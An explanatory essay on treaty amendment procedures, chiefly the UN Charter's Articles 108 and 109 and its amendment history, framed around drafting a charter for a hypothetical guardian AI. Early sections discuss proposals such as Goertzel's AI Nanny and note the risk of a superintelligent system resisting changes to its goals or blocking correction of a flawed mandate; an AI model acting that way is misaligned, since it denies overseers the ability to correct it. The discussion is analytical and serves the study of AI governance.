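# How international treaties are amended, and what a charter for a guardian AI could borrow

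## What a guardian AI charter is and how treaties are changed

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, that would prevent catastrophes but not otherwise govern human affairs. Nobody has built one. Its charter would be the founding text that sets its mandate, the limits on that mandate, and how both may be changed. A global AI authority, an international body of states, would hold the charter, oversee the system and decide on changes. States have never written such a charter, but they have long experience of changing treaties, which raises some of the same hard problems, such as who may reopen a founding agreement and what happens to a member that votes against a change.

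### Where the idea comes from

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His "Sysop" is a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could ask it for almost anything, but it would refuse requests that broke its citizenship rules, such as killing someone or using more than one's share of the Solar System's resources. In the glossary, Yudkowsky calls it "A living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

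Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting a single underlying system. If many superintelligent AIs each ran a separate community, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor and conquer everyone who lacked an impregnable defence. But if defences were impregnable, a ruler could torture the people behind them and no outsider could intervene. Yudkowsky thought a Sysop could prevent both while staying almost invisible. People could do anything with the matter they controlled, and the Sysop would step in only if they tried something like turning it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. He did not insist on this design. He thought its merit depended on its predicted consequences, which the AI would have to judge for itself.

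A decade later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more modest and temporary "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. It would restrain dangerous technologies while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the transition that follows once machines greatly exceed human intelligence. It would then cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that prevents the transition permanently. The nanny's mandate is wider than a guardian AI's, since it includes helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

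Goertzel's list of built-in goals looks much like a constitution. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from modifying its own goals and from taking any action that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Its power would expire on a fixed date, and it would have to stay open to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. But the list has no amendment procedure. Nobody has the power to alter the goals, and the duty of openness covers only complaints that the system has misread them, not complaints that the goals themselves are wrong.

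There is also a technical objection to the whole idea. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon held that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably benefits humans at any level of intelligence. If they are right, building a guardian AI is not a way around those problems, and it would still need a charter and a way to change it.

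### Too rigid or too loose

Lawyers call a provision entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary decision. A guardian AI's mandate seems to need strong entrenchment, but if nobody can change the mandate, nobody can correct its mistakes. Goertzel considered what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the AI nanny started work, when it was too late to undo it. His entire reply was "Oops." He also addressed the worry that imprecise goals might drift from their intended meaning while the AI blocks any correction, and conceded that this problem has no perfect solution. He pointed to the nanny's duty of openness, but granted that the nanny might misread that duty too.

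Even Goertzel's 200-year expiry date has this weakness. If researchers learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, the world would still have to wait another 180. He recommended patience, arguing that life under a well-functioning nanny would be pleasant, but this doesn't help people if the nanny works badly.

A mandate can also be too easy to change. A coalition with enough votes could capture it, expanding the system's powers and using them against rivals. Members under pressure could also remove a limit during the very emergency it was written for. Goertzel's critics raised a cruder form of capture, in which the developers secretly install an override that makes the nanny obey them alone. He replied that the developers would have a reason not to create one, since people who suspected it existed might seize and torture them for the password. He added that an open, international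 and democratic development process would make a secret override less likely. A lax amendment rule would weaken that safeguard, because it would let a temporary majority gain the same control openly and legally.

Every constitution faces some version of this dilemma, but it is more serious for a guardian AI. States can ignore a bad treaty, delay complying with it or withdraw from it. A guardian able to enforce its own mandate could prevent all three.

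In 2001, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI which treats its highest goals as correct by definition has a motive to resist any attempt to change them. He proposed giving it goals that it could regard as wrong or incomplete. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) went further and described an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, using a process able to rewrite or entirely replace itself. In that design, the machine works out what people would wish to change and makes the amendment itself, without a vote. Under a charter held by states, the states would decide on amendments instead. That arrangement depends on an AI that will accept a lawful amendment as readily as it accepted the original text, and only engineers can supply one.

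### The stages of treaty change

The general rules on making and changing treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the rules for making a treaty apply to that agreement. An amendment is therefore itself a treaty and goes through much the same stages as the original.

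Anyone who proposes amending a multilateral treaty for all its parties must notify every state that has consented to the treaty. Each of those states has a right to take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating any resulting text.

Adoption settles the wording. By default, all the states that took part in drafting must consent. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption by itself does not bind any state, even one whose delegate voted in favour.

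Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, given through its own constitutional process, often a vote in the legislature. Some treaties use another name for this step, such as "acceptance" in the IAEA Statute. The state normally completes it by lodging a document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Many amendments stall at this step. The government that voted for the text may lose office, or its legislature may never find time for a vote, and the Convention sets no deadline.

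A change enters into force when it becomes legally binding. The text usually sets the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. If it does not, every negotiating state must consent first, so a single state can delay the change for all the others.

Two rules can give a text some legal effect between its adoption and its entry into force. A state that has signed a text subject to ratification must not act to defeat its object and purpose, at least until it has made clear that it will not join. States may also agree to apply a text provisionally before it enters into force. Provisional application could matter a great deal for a guardian AI, since a newly discovered danger might cause harm before dozens of parliaments approve the text.

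### Whom an amendment binds

The most important default, in Article 40, is that an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it. Suppose a treaty lets states A, B and C each keep ten units of a dangerous material. They negotiate an amendment that cuts the limit to five, and A and B accept it but C does not. Once the amendment is in force, the limit of five applies between A and B, but the limit of ten still applies between C and each of them. If state D joins later without declaring a different intention, it is bound by the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and by the original treaty in its dealings with C.

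Article 41 covers changes that two or more parties make to the treaty between themselves alone. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty doesn't address such changes, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, or concern a provision on which the working of the whole treaty depends. The parties making the change normally have to notify the others.

These rules protect the principle that a state takes on obligations only by consent, but they also allow a treaty to fragment into different versions for different states. An extradition treaty can still work after this happens, because each pair of states can apply its own version. Fragmentation is harder to manage in a treaty that creates an institution, since a council cannot have fifteen seats for some of its members and twenty for the others. It would be harder still with a guardian AI, because a single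 system that watches for threats across the whole world could hardly follow the old limits on its powers for the states that refused an amendment and the new limits for everyone else.

But a treaty can replace this default. Article 40 opens with the words "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", and drafters have used that freedom in very different ways. They can, for instance, let a large majority bind the minority, give some states a veto, or let a dissenting state leave.

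The Convention applies only to treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them, so it does not formally govern the UN Charter of 1945 or the IAEA Statute of 1956. It does cover the Montreal Protocol of 1987 among states that had already joined the Convention by then. All three treaties have their own amendment clauses, so the default rules are useful mainly for showing where the drafters chose to depart from them.

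### Three regimes

The UN Charter is the founding treaty of the United Nations. Delegates signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and it entered into force that October. The UN's first purpose is to maintain international peace and security. It now has 193 member states, each with one vote in the General Assembly. The Security Council, with fifteen members, can impose sanctions and authorise force, and its decisions bind all UN members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto a change to the UN Charter. The UN Charter is the closest of the three texts to a guardian AI's charter in the power it confers.

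The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and entered into force in July 1957. The agency's task is to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its members, about 180 states, meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. A 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency between meetings, and the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology to sit on the next Board. The Board also appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval. Writers on AI often take the agency as a model because it inspects a technology that is both useful and dangerous. Amendments to the Statute need ratification by a large share of the members.

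The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. Its parent treaty is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which is unrelated to the Vienna convention on treaty law. Every UN member state belongs to the protocol. The parties make decisions at an annual Meeting of the Parties, expert panels advise them on the science and the available substitutes, and a Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for compliance. The drafters expected scientific knowledge to change, so they allowed the parties to tighten some controls without ratification.

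### What to ask of an amendment procedure

Six questions bring out the differences between these procedures, and they apply equally to the drafts that now exist for a global AI authority.

- Who may propose a change? If any member can, the agenda is open to all. If only a council can, the council decides which faults anyone gets to discuss.
- Who adopts the text, and by what majority? Some rules count all members alike, while others require a majority within each of two groups, or the agreement of particular states.
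- Who must ratify it? The number matters, and so does whether certain states have to be among them.
- Whom does the change bind once it is in force? It may bind every member or only those that accepted it, and a member that objects may or may not have a right to leave.
- How long does it take? The written deadlines are a poor guide here, because most of the delay arises in national capitals.
- Who can block it? A formal veto is easy to find in the text. A state can also block a change by doing nothing, if the rule needs its ratification and the state never gets round to it.

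## The permanent members' veto over changes to the UN Charter

An amendment to the UN Charter binds every member state once it is in force, including states that voted against it. But any one of the five permanent members can stop it from entering into force. Both rules come from Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*.

### How Article 108 works

An amendment first needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of the General Assembly, whereas the usual rule at a treaty conference counts only the states present and voting. With 193 members, the text needs 129 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. No state has a veto at this stage, and the Assembly could adopt a text even if all five permanent members voted against it.

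The permanent members can veto an amendment when it comes up for ratification. Two-thirds of the UN's members must ratify it, each through its own constitutional process, and all five permanent members must be among them. Jordan Ryan's *Reviewing the UN Charter* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, puts the present threshold at 129 ratifications. Any 65 states can therefore block an amendment together, because only 128 would be left. One permanent member can block it alone, even if the other 192 members ratify.

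A permanent member can veto an amendment by never ratifying it, since Article 108 sets no deadline. It may even block an amendment that its own government wants. In the United States, treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 senators could stop a change that every government favoured.

Once an amendment meets both thresholds, it takes effect "for all Members of the United Nations", whereas the default in treaty law is that an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. The depositary's record of the first amendments, the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, lists only 107 parties, yet the amended articles apply to all 193 members. Article 108 thus gives most states less protection than ordinary treaty law does, but the five permanent members have much more because each can veto an amendment.

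Article 108 of the UN Charter also governs changes to itself, so a proposal to lower its threshold, or to drop the requirement that all five permanent members ratify, would need ratification by all five. A review conference under Article 109 could not avoid this, because that article has the same ratification rule. The requirement also protects the permanent members' better-known veto in the Security Council. If two-thirds of the UN's members could amend the UN Charter on their own, they could abolish that veto.

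### The amendments so far

Member states have amended the UN Charter in three rounds, which the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* summarises. Two of the rounds involved the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's economic and social work.

| Adopted | Change | For–against–abstaining | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | Security Council enlarged from 11 to 15 members, with 9 votes needed for a decision instead of 7 | 97–11–4 | 31 August 1965 |
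| 17 December 1963 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 members | 96–11–5 | 31 August 1965 |
| 20 December 1965 | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from 7 to 9 | No vote taken | 12 June 1968 |
| 20 December 1971 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 members | 105–2–15 | 24 September 1973 |

Nobody has amended the text since 1973. Every change so far concerned the size of a council or the number of votes it needs.

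### The enlargement of 1963

The UN began with 51 members and a Security Council of 11, six of them elected for two-year terms. By December 1963 decolonisation had helped raise the membership to 113, and more than half of the members were African and Asian states. Competition for the elected seats was so close that rival candidates sometimes split a term, as Czechoslovakia and Malaysia did for 1964 and 1965. In *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* (1965), Egon Schwelb, a lawyer at Yale, lists five such cases since 1955 and gives a detailed history of the amendments.

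The new members mainly wanted seats. In the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), Indonesia's delegate recalled that members had worried mostly about the veto when the Assembly first seriously discussed reviewing the UN Charter, about ten years earlier. As new states joined, attention moved to enlarging the two councils, so the proposal that reached a vote left the veto unchanged.

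On 17 December, the last day of the session, the Soviet Union and France asked the Assembly to postpone the decision. The Soviet delegate, Fedorenko, said that Moscow supported fairer representation for Africa and Asia but that no amendment could be lawful without the People's Republic of China. The Soviet Union did not recognise the rival government in Taipei, which then held China's seat. Fedorenko added that Beijing preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania's delegate, defending Beijing, called this a distortion and said that Beijing had not opposed enlargement but had only declined to commit itself to anything while it remained outside the UN. France's delegate said that a decision without unanimous support would not bring enlargement any closer, and appealed to the "delicate equilibrium" on which the UN Charter rested.

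The African and Asian delegations refused to wait, and Ethiopia's delegate said that they had already negotiated for more than six weeks. The delegate of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, said openly that the Assembly should vote first to put the members' wishes on record, and that governments could then hold talks to create the conditions for ratification.

The Security Council amendment needed 76 votes in the Assembly and received 97. France, the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union's allies cast the 11 votes against it. Britain, the United States, Portugal and South Africa abstained. Of the governments holding permanent seats, only the one in Taipei voted in favour, and it abstained on the Economic and Social Council amendment.

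The Assembly asked members to ratify by September 1965. The Soviet Union did so on 10 February 1965, before any other permanent member. Britain followed in June, Taipei on 2 August and France on 24 August. By the end of July more than 80 states, over two-thirds of the members, had ratified, so for the last month the only ratifications still needed were from permanent members. The amendments entered into force on 31 August, the day the United States deposited its ratification.

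### Why the permanent members changed course

The Soviet reversal is the hardest to explain, because the Soviet Union never gave a reason for it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1965 that the United States had heard none. One obstacle had certainly gone, since Beijing had announced that it would not object to the amendments even before it regained its seat. The Soviet Union cited this announcement when it protested that Taipei's ratification had no legal force. Politics probably mattered too, because the Soviet Union presented itself as the champion of newly independent states, and Albania had accused it before the whole Assembly of using China as an excuse.

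If the Soviet protest was right that Beijing was the only lawful holder of China's seat, then one permanent member never ratified the first amendments to the UN Charter and merely let them pass. The Secretary-General, as depositary, counted Taipei's instrument of ratification, and the enlarged Council began work in 1966. Even a rule as strict as Article 108 therefore depended on someone deciding which government represented China.

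France had a more calculated reason for accepting four more seats on the Security Council, where it held a veto. According to Schwelb, the rapporteur of the French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee said that France supported fair geographical distribution, but also that a more representative Council would be a necessary counterweight to the General Assembly. France thought the General Assembly had taken on too much, and wanted decisions on peace and security to return to the Council.

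Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Senate committee that a majority of 9 out of 15 would work much like the old 7 out of 11, and that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto. The proportions support this. Defeating a proposal by withholding votes took five members out of 11 under the old rule and seven out of 15 under the new one. Schwelb was less confident, because Stevenson's forecast assumed that Britain, France and the United States would vote together. They had disagreed over the Dominican crisis that spring.

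Britain had complained during the debate that governments could hardly ratify an enlargement without knowing who would fill the seats. The resolution addressed this by assigning the elected seats by region, with five of the ten going to Africa and Asia.

The permanent members did give up some power. Before the enlargement, a resolution that all five supported needed the votes of two elected members. Afterwards it needed four. The ten elected members could also carry a procedural decision by themselves, which the original six could not. But each permanent member kept its veto over the Council's substantive decisions and over future amendments. Ryan thinks the five governments reconsidered because of the influence of a UN membership transformed by decolonisation, and adds that it is harder to make powerful states surrender a privilege than accept more members on the Council.

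The case also shows the value of separating adoption from ratification. A permanent member that voted no in December 1963 had the next 20 months to decide whether to withhold ratification and block a change that 97 other governments had voted for.

### The correction of 1965 and the enlargement of 1971

The 1963 Charter amendments raised the Security Council's normal majority to nine votes but, through an oversight, left Article 109 allowing seven Council votes to help call a review conference. In the UN General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations* (1965), members agreed to replace "seven" with "nine" in one sentence. They did so without a vote, according to the United Nations table of resolutions.

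This one-word correction took almost two and a half years to enter into force, longer than either of the contested enlargements. France, the last of the five permanent members to ratify, did so in October 1967, according to the United Nations ratification record. After that, only ratifications by other members were missing, and it took nearly eight more months to reach the required two-thirds, with Botswana's ratification on 12 June 1968. Nobody seems to have objected to the correction, but few governments had any reason to hurry.

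The second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council repeated the pattern of 1963. In the recorded vote on the UN General Assembly's *Enlargement of the Economic and Social Council* (1971), France and Britain voted against, the Soviet Union abstained and the United States voted in favour. China, whose seat had passed to Beijing two months earlier, did not vote, but all five later ratified the amendment. The foreign affairs committee of the French Senate recommended approving it, although France had voted against it in the General Assembly. China ratified in September 1972 and the United States a year later. According to the United Nations record, the amendment again entered into force on the day the United States ratified it.

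Every amendment the Assembly has adopted has become law, so no permanent member has ever used Article 108 to block one. The veto can still do harm by discouraging proposals, since governments have little reason to spend years negotiating a text they expect one of the five to refuse. The voting record would not show this effect. Attention shifted from the veto to seats in the 1950s, which fits this explanation, but Indonesia's delegate attributed the shift to the arrival of new members, and the two causes are hard to separate.

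### What remains in the text

Articles 53, 77 and 107 of the UN Charter still contain special provisions for "enemy" states, meaning those that fought against a signatory of the Charter in the Second World War. Article 53 allows regional enforcement action against such a state without the Security Council's authorisation if the state renews a policy of aggression. Article 107 preserves action that the victorious governments took or authorised as a result of the war. By the 1990s the General Assembly regarded these provisions as obsolete, and in 1995 it recommended removing them, as torre.news' *Beijing and Tokyo clash over 'enemy state' clause in UN Charter* recounts, but member states never completed an amendment. Germany and Japan have both asked for the provisions to be deleted, according to the encyclopedia entry *Enemy state clauses*.

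The clauses became a political issue again in November 2025. Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested that Chinese military action against Taiwan could justify a Japanese response. China put political and economic pressure on her government, Michigan Public reported in *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2025). On 21 November the Chinese embassy in Tokyo cited the clauses on social media, in Chinese and Japanese. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the post said that they allowed the wartime victors to take military measures, without prior authorisation from the Council, against former Axis powers that pursued aggressive policies. Japan's government spokesman, Minoru Kihara, called the claim "totally unacceptable" and contrary to the facts, Kyodo News reported in *China's UN enemy-clause claim 'unacceptable'–Japan*.

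Japan could point to the Assembly's view that the clauses were out of date. But the Assembly cannot delete any part of the UN Charter by recommendation, so the Chinese embassy could still quote them. Deletion may also have become harder, because China would have to ratify it and now has a use for the text. An obsolete clause left in a guardian AI's charter could be more dangerous, because the system would have to decide whether the clause still authorised it to act, and a wrong decision could do more harm than a diplomatic dispute.

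Reform of the Security Council is also unfinished. The Council has had 15 members since the first amendments, while the UN has grown from 113 members to 193. Governments have been negotiating since 2009, and in November 2026 Ryan reported that they still had not agreed on a package. Making the Council more representative or formally limiting the veto would require amending the Charter. In September 2026 Takaichi told the Assembly that the Charter, now 81 years old, should be reviewed.

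The permanent members' veto can't fully explain this deadlock. Negotiators have not produced a text for the Assembly to adopt, so no permanent member has yet had to refuse one. A coalition of 65 ordinary members could also block a reform that gave permanent seats to their rivals. Still, any reform needs the agreement of all five permanent members, three of which have lately been working more closely together. On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which commentators compared with the Yalta meeting of 1945. Ryan (2026), in *After Shenzhen, the Wider UN Membership Must Shape Reform*, argued that the other members should not leave the UN's future to the great powers.

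### Do great powers need a veto over amendments?

Defenders of the veto point to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The United States never joined it, and Germany and Japan announced their withdrawal in 1933. The founders of the UN wanted every great power to be a member, and the veto was one of the concessions this required. It had to cover Charter amendments as well as Security Council decisions, because otherwise a later amendment could have taken away a great power's protection.

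The same argument applies after the founding. A great power that loses an important vote may leave, or may stay and refuse to comply. On the day the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council, it also approved funds for the Emergency Force, the peacekeepers it had sent to the Middle East in 1956, by 77 votes to 11 with 20 abstentions. The Soviet delegation announced that it did not consider itself bound and would not pay, and the majority had no means of collecting the Soviet share. The dispute was over money and the Soviet Union remained a member, so the episode is better evidence that great powers defy majorities than that they leave.

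Critics see the veto as an unjustified privilege. In *The UN Charter*, the columnist Emile Amin (2026) calls it a blemish on the UN's record and recalls that the founders agreed on the Charter's text only after adding an article on reviewing it. If other states accepted the veto in the belief that they could revisit it, that article gave them little in return, because the permanent members can block any revision.

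The defence explains why certain states had to be satisfied in 1945, but not why the same five should hold the privilege indefinitely, whatever happens to their power. Article 108 sets no test that a permanent member must keep passing and no date on which the privilege lapses.

The threat to leave is largely untested. France and the Soviet Union lost the vote in 1963, France and Britain lost it in 1971, and all three stayed and ratified. But those amendments left their vetoes intact, so these cases are weak evidence of what a permanent member would do if an amendment took its veto away. A better reply is that the veto covers more than its justification supports. A great power might well refuse to join a body that could strip it of its status or send its soldiers to war, but it is hard to believe that one would have refused because it could not veto the correction of "seven" to "nine".

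The argument that powerful states would not join without a veto would be stronger for a guardian AI's charter than it was in 1945. A state that could build a rival system, or sabotage the guardian before it was ready, could demand a great deal in return for signing, and it would demand more if it expected the guardian to be able to stop it from leaving later. But a veto would also do more harm to the other states, because the guardian could keep enforcing a mistaken mandate for as long as one government refused to ratify the correction.

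## The UN Charter review conference that was never held

The UN Charter has two amendment clauses, Articles 108 and 109. Article 109 lets all the members hold a conference to review the whole text, and no permanent member can veto the decision to call one. In 1955 the General Assembly decided to hold such a conference, but it never set a date.

### The bargain of 1945

The plan the great powers brought to San Francisco gave each of them a veto over amendments as well as Security Council decisions. New Zealand's prime minister, Peter Fraser, accepted that they sincerely wanted to preserve their unity, but thought the veto would work against it. He asked them to exempt amendments, according to a May 1945 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. American delegation minutes published by the US State Department show that small states also wanted an unrestricted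 right to leave the UN, because the great powers could veto any amendment.

The great powers kept both vetoes. In return, the smaller states got a clause that would automatically put a proposal for a review conference on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, if no conference had met by then. A review after ten years made sense because the drafters had worked in wartime, without knowing what kind of world would follow. Iraq's delegate, Al-Jamali, who had been at San Francisco, recalled this in the UN General Assembly's *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members*.

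The Charter guaranteed only that the question of holding a review conference would be put on the General Assembly's agenda, and the Assembly did take it up in 1955. Campaigners now describe the failure to hold the conference as a broken promise. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* argues that a temporary compromise has become a permanent hierarchy.

### Who can call a conference

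Under Article 109, as the United Nations publishes it, calling a conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, now 129, and of "any nine members" of the Security Council. The word "any" means that permanent members have no veto. The original rule required seven votes from a Council of 11 with only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to agree. The Council now has ten elected members, so nine of them could supply the required Council votes even if all five permanent members voted against a conference.

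Each state would have one vote at the review conference, and a two-thirds majority could recommend changes to the UN Charter. But Article 109, like Article 108, requires two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, to ratify any change. A majority could therefore make the permanent members debate their veto in public, but could not take it away.

Paragraph 3 of the article lowered the Assembly's threshold from two-thirds of the members to a simple majority, but only for the 1955 session. The UN had 60 members that autumn, so calling a conference required 31 votes in the Assembly instead of 40, along with seven in the Security Council. Thailand's delegate, Prince Wan Waithayakon, pointed out that the two-thirds rule would apply again if the session ended without a decision. Supporters of a review therefore had a strong reason to pass something in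 1955, even if they could not agree on a date.

### The decision of 1955

The United States wanted a clear decision to hold a conference, with a preparatory commission to recommend the date, but Britain did not. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1955) records that in September British diplomats informally gave the Americans a draft under which the Assembly would call a conference desirable "at an appropriate time". Washington objected that this wording was in effect a "decision to decide", and used the telegram to ask its delegation to have it removed. It calculated that the British plan would delay any conference until at least 1960.

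The phrase stayed in. In exchange, the Americans got an earlier deadline for the committee that would recommend a date, and firmer wording that a conference "shall be held". The two governments then argued over who should sit on that committee. Washington rejected Belgium, which it considered entirely negative about a review. By the American count in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1955), a 15-member committee that included Belgium would have had six opponents of a review, five supporters and four moderates. In the end the sponsors gave every UN member a seat, partly because they expected new states to join soon.

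The UN General Assembly's *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members* (1955) records the final debate on 21 November. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, identified the weakness of the resolution when he said that the appropriate time for a conference might come in six months, two years or 100 years. He also objected to the word "shall" because it committed later sessions to a conference that might come under political pressure at a bad moment. Britain's delegate, Sir Pierson Dixon, reassured doubters that the committee would be free to report in 1957 that the time had not yet come.

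Syria proposed deleting the decision and asking the committee whether a review was desirable. The Assembly rejected this by 35 votes to 14, with 9 abstentions. The American delegate, Bell, supported the compromise by quoting Sir Leslie Munro of New Zealand. Munro had challenged the argument that a review would achieve nothing while relations between the powers were bad and would be unnecessary once they improved, which would have ruled out a review in any circumstances. He did not accept that better relations would make a review unnecessary.

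The Assembly then adopted the text as resolution 992 (X), by 43 votes to 6 with 9 abstentions. The Soviet Union, four of its allies and Syria voted against it, and India abstained. The special low threshold was not needed, since 43 votes would have met the ordinary two-thirds rule. But the sponsors had won that many votes by leaving out the date, which governments disagreed about.

The Security Council concurred on 16 December by nine votes to one, according to the voting record of the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* (1955). France abstained and the Soviet Union voted no. On most important questions the Soviet vote would have been a veto, but under Article 109 it counted as an ordinary vote.

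### Why governments preferred delay

The Soviet Union said openly that the UN Charter was adequate and that a review would not build confidence between states. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* describes other governments' doubts. Many expected Moscow to refuse to ratify anything important, and few wanted to take on new security commitments. They tended to blame the UN's failures on its members' policies, which a new text would not fix. Some also feared that a conference would increase tension, both with the Soviet Union and among the Western states.

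Apart from the Soviet bloc, Britain and France were the strongest opponents. The position paper noted that anti-colonial and poorer countries wanted amendments that not all the permanent members would ratify, "quite aside from the USSR". Britain would consider narrow changes. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*, sent in June 1955, reports that Dixon suggested Article 108 would be a better way to enlarge the Security Council or change the rules for admitting members, but did not want to open up the whole Charter.

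The United States was the main advocate of a conference, but it ruled out 1956 because of its presidential election. In August its mission reported in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* (1955) that reactions were "lukewarm" and that delegations kept asking what the conference was for. The only concrete American proposal was to end the veto over admitting new members. Delegations replied that if Moscow were willing to ratify such an amendment, it would already have agreed to majority voting on admissions, and the conference would be unnecessary. In December a political deal admitted 16 states without any amendment.

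The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, hoped that a conference would put the Soviet Union under enough public pressure to accept some changes. He also told colleagues that the two or three years before a conference offered "tremendous psychological possibilities" for embarrassing the Soviet side, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Eighth Meeting of the Delegation* (1955). Bell said at the same meeting that no other delegation was very enthusiastic about a review. There was little pressure on anyone to name a date, because the United States could use the delay and opponents of a review wanted it to last.

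### The committee that never found the time

The committee of all members first met on 3 June 1957. That day it elected its officers and voted 67–0, with 9 abstentions, to recommend that it stay in existence and report again by 1959. Its first report, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957), made no other recommendation on a conference.

The committee's next report, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1959), describes a disagreement over whether and when to hold a review. Ghana, Ceylon and the Philippines wanted a definite date. Most speakers thought a review would be useful because the world had changed so much since 1945, but they said it was the wrong time and hoped coming negotiations would improve the atmosphere. The Soviet Union, Romania and Poland wanted to disband the committee and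 said no review could lawfully take place without the People's Republic of China. The committee voted 71–0, with 9 abstentions, to continue.

The UN General Assembly kept renewing the committee, though its 1961 report was only three pages long and its 1965 report only two. The committee did contribute to one real change. The resolution that enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council cited its conclusions (UN General Assembly, 1963). But the Assembly adopted those amendments under Article 108, without calling a review conference, much as Dixon had suggested eight years earlier. Since governments could agree on seats this way, they no longer had the most practical reason for holding a conference.

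In 1967 the committee's rapporteur, the future Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim, proposed keeping the committee in existence but no longer setting a date for its next report. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967), any member could ask the Secretary-General to convene the committee, but the Secretary-General would first consult the other members on whether a meeting was desirable. The Assembly agreed on 5 December without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on arrangements for a conference* (1967). Its resolution neither abolished the committee nor withdrew the 1955 decision.

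Colombia put Charter review back on the Assembly's agenda in 1969, as the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* recounts, and this led in the 1970s to a new Special Committee on the Charter. During the preparations for 1955, the UN had also begun compiling a detailed study of how its main bodies applied each article, to help delegates decide about a conference. It still publishes the study as the *Repertory of Practice of United Nations Organs*.

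### How to write a review clause

Paragraph 3 of Article 109 set a date for discussing a review conference but not for holding one. Menon argued that the Assembly had satisfied the letter of the clause just by putting the item on its agenda and debating it. If members failed to decide, the only penalty was that the lower threshold would expire, and they could avoid that by adopting a decision that required nothing of them. After that, they could postpone the conference without penalty. Members content with the existing text could support a review in principle and say, often truthfully, that the time was wrong.

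The IAEA Statute of 1956 dealt with part of this problem. Article XVIII required the General Conference to consider a general review of the Statute at its fifth annual session. If a majority of those present and voting approved, the review would take place at the following year's session, so members could not approve a review and leave its date open. They could raise the question again in later years under the same majority rule, so a refusal did not make the next attempt harder. No general review followed the fifth session, in 1961, though that session approved a narrower amendment to the Statute. A firm date stops members from agreeing to a review and then never holding it, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree to one.

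The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, goes further by requiring a review conference after five years and letting a majority of its parties call another every five years after that. In 1995 the parties agreed to keep holding one every five years. The conferences do take place, but the parties try to settle the final document by consensus, so one government can block it. Of the ten conferences between 1975 and 2022, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final document. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the document over a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had occupied.

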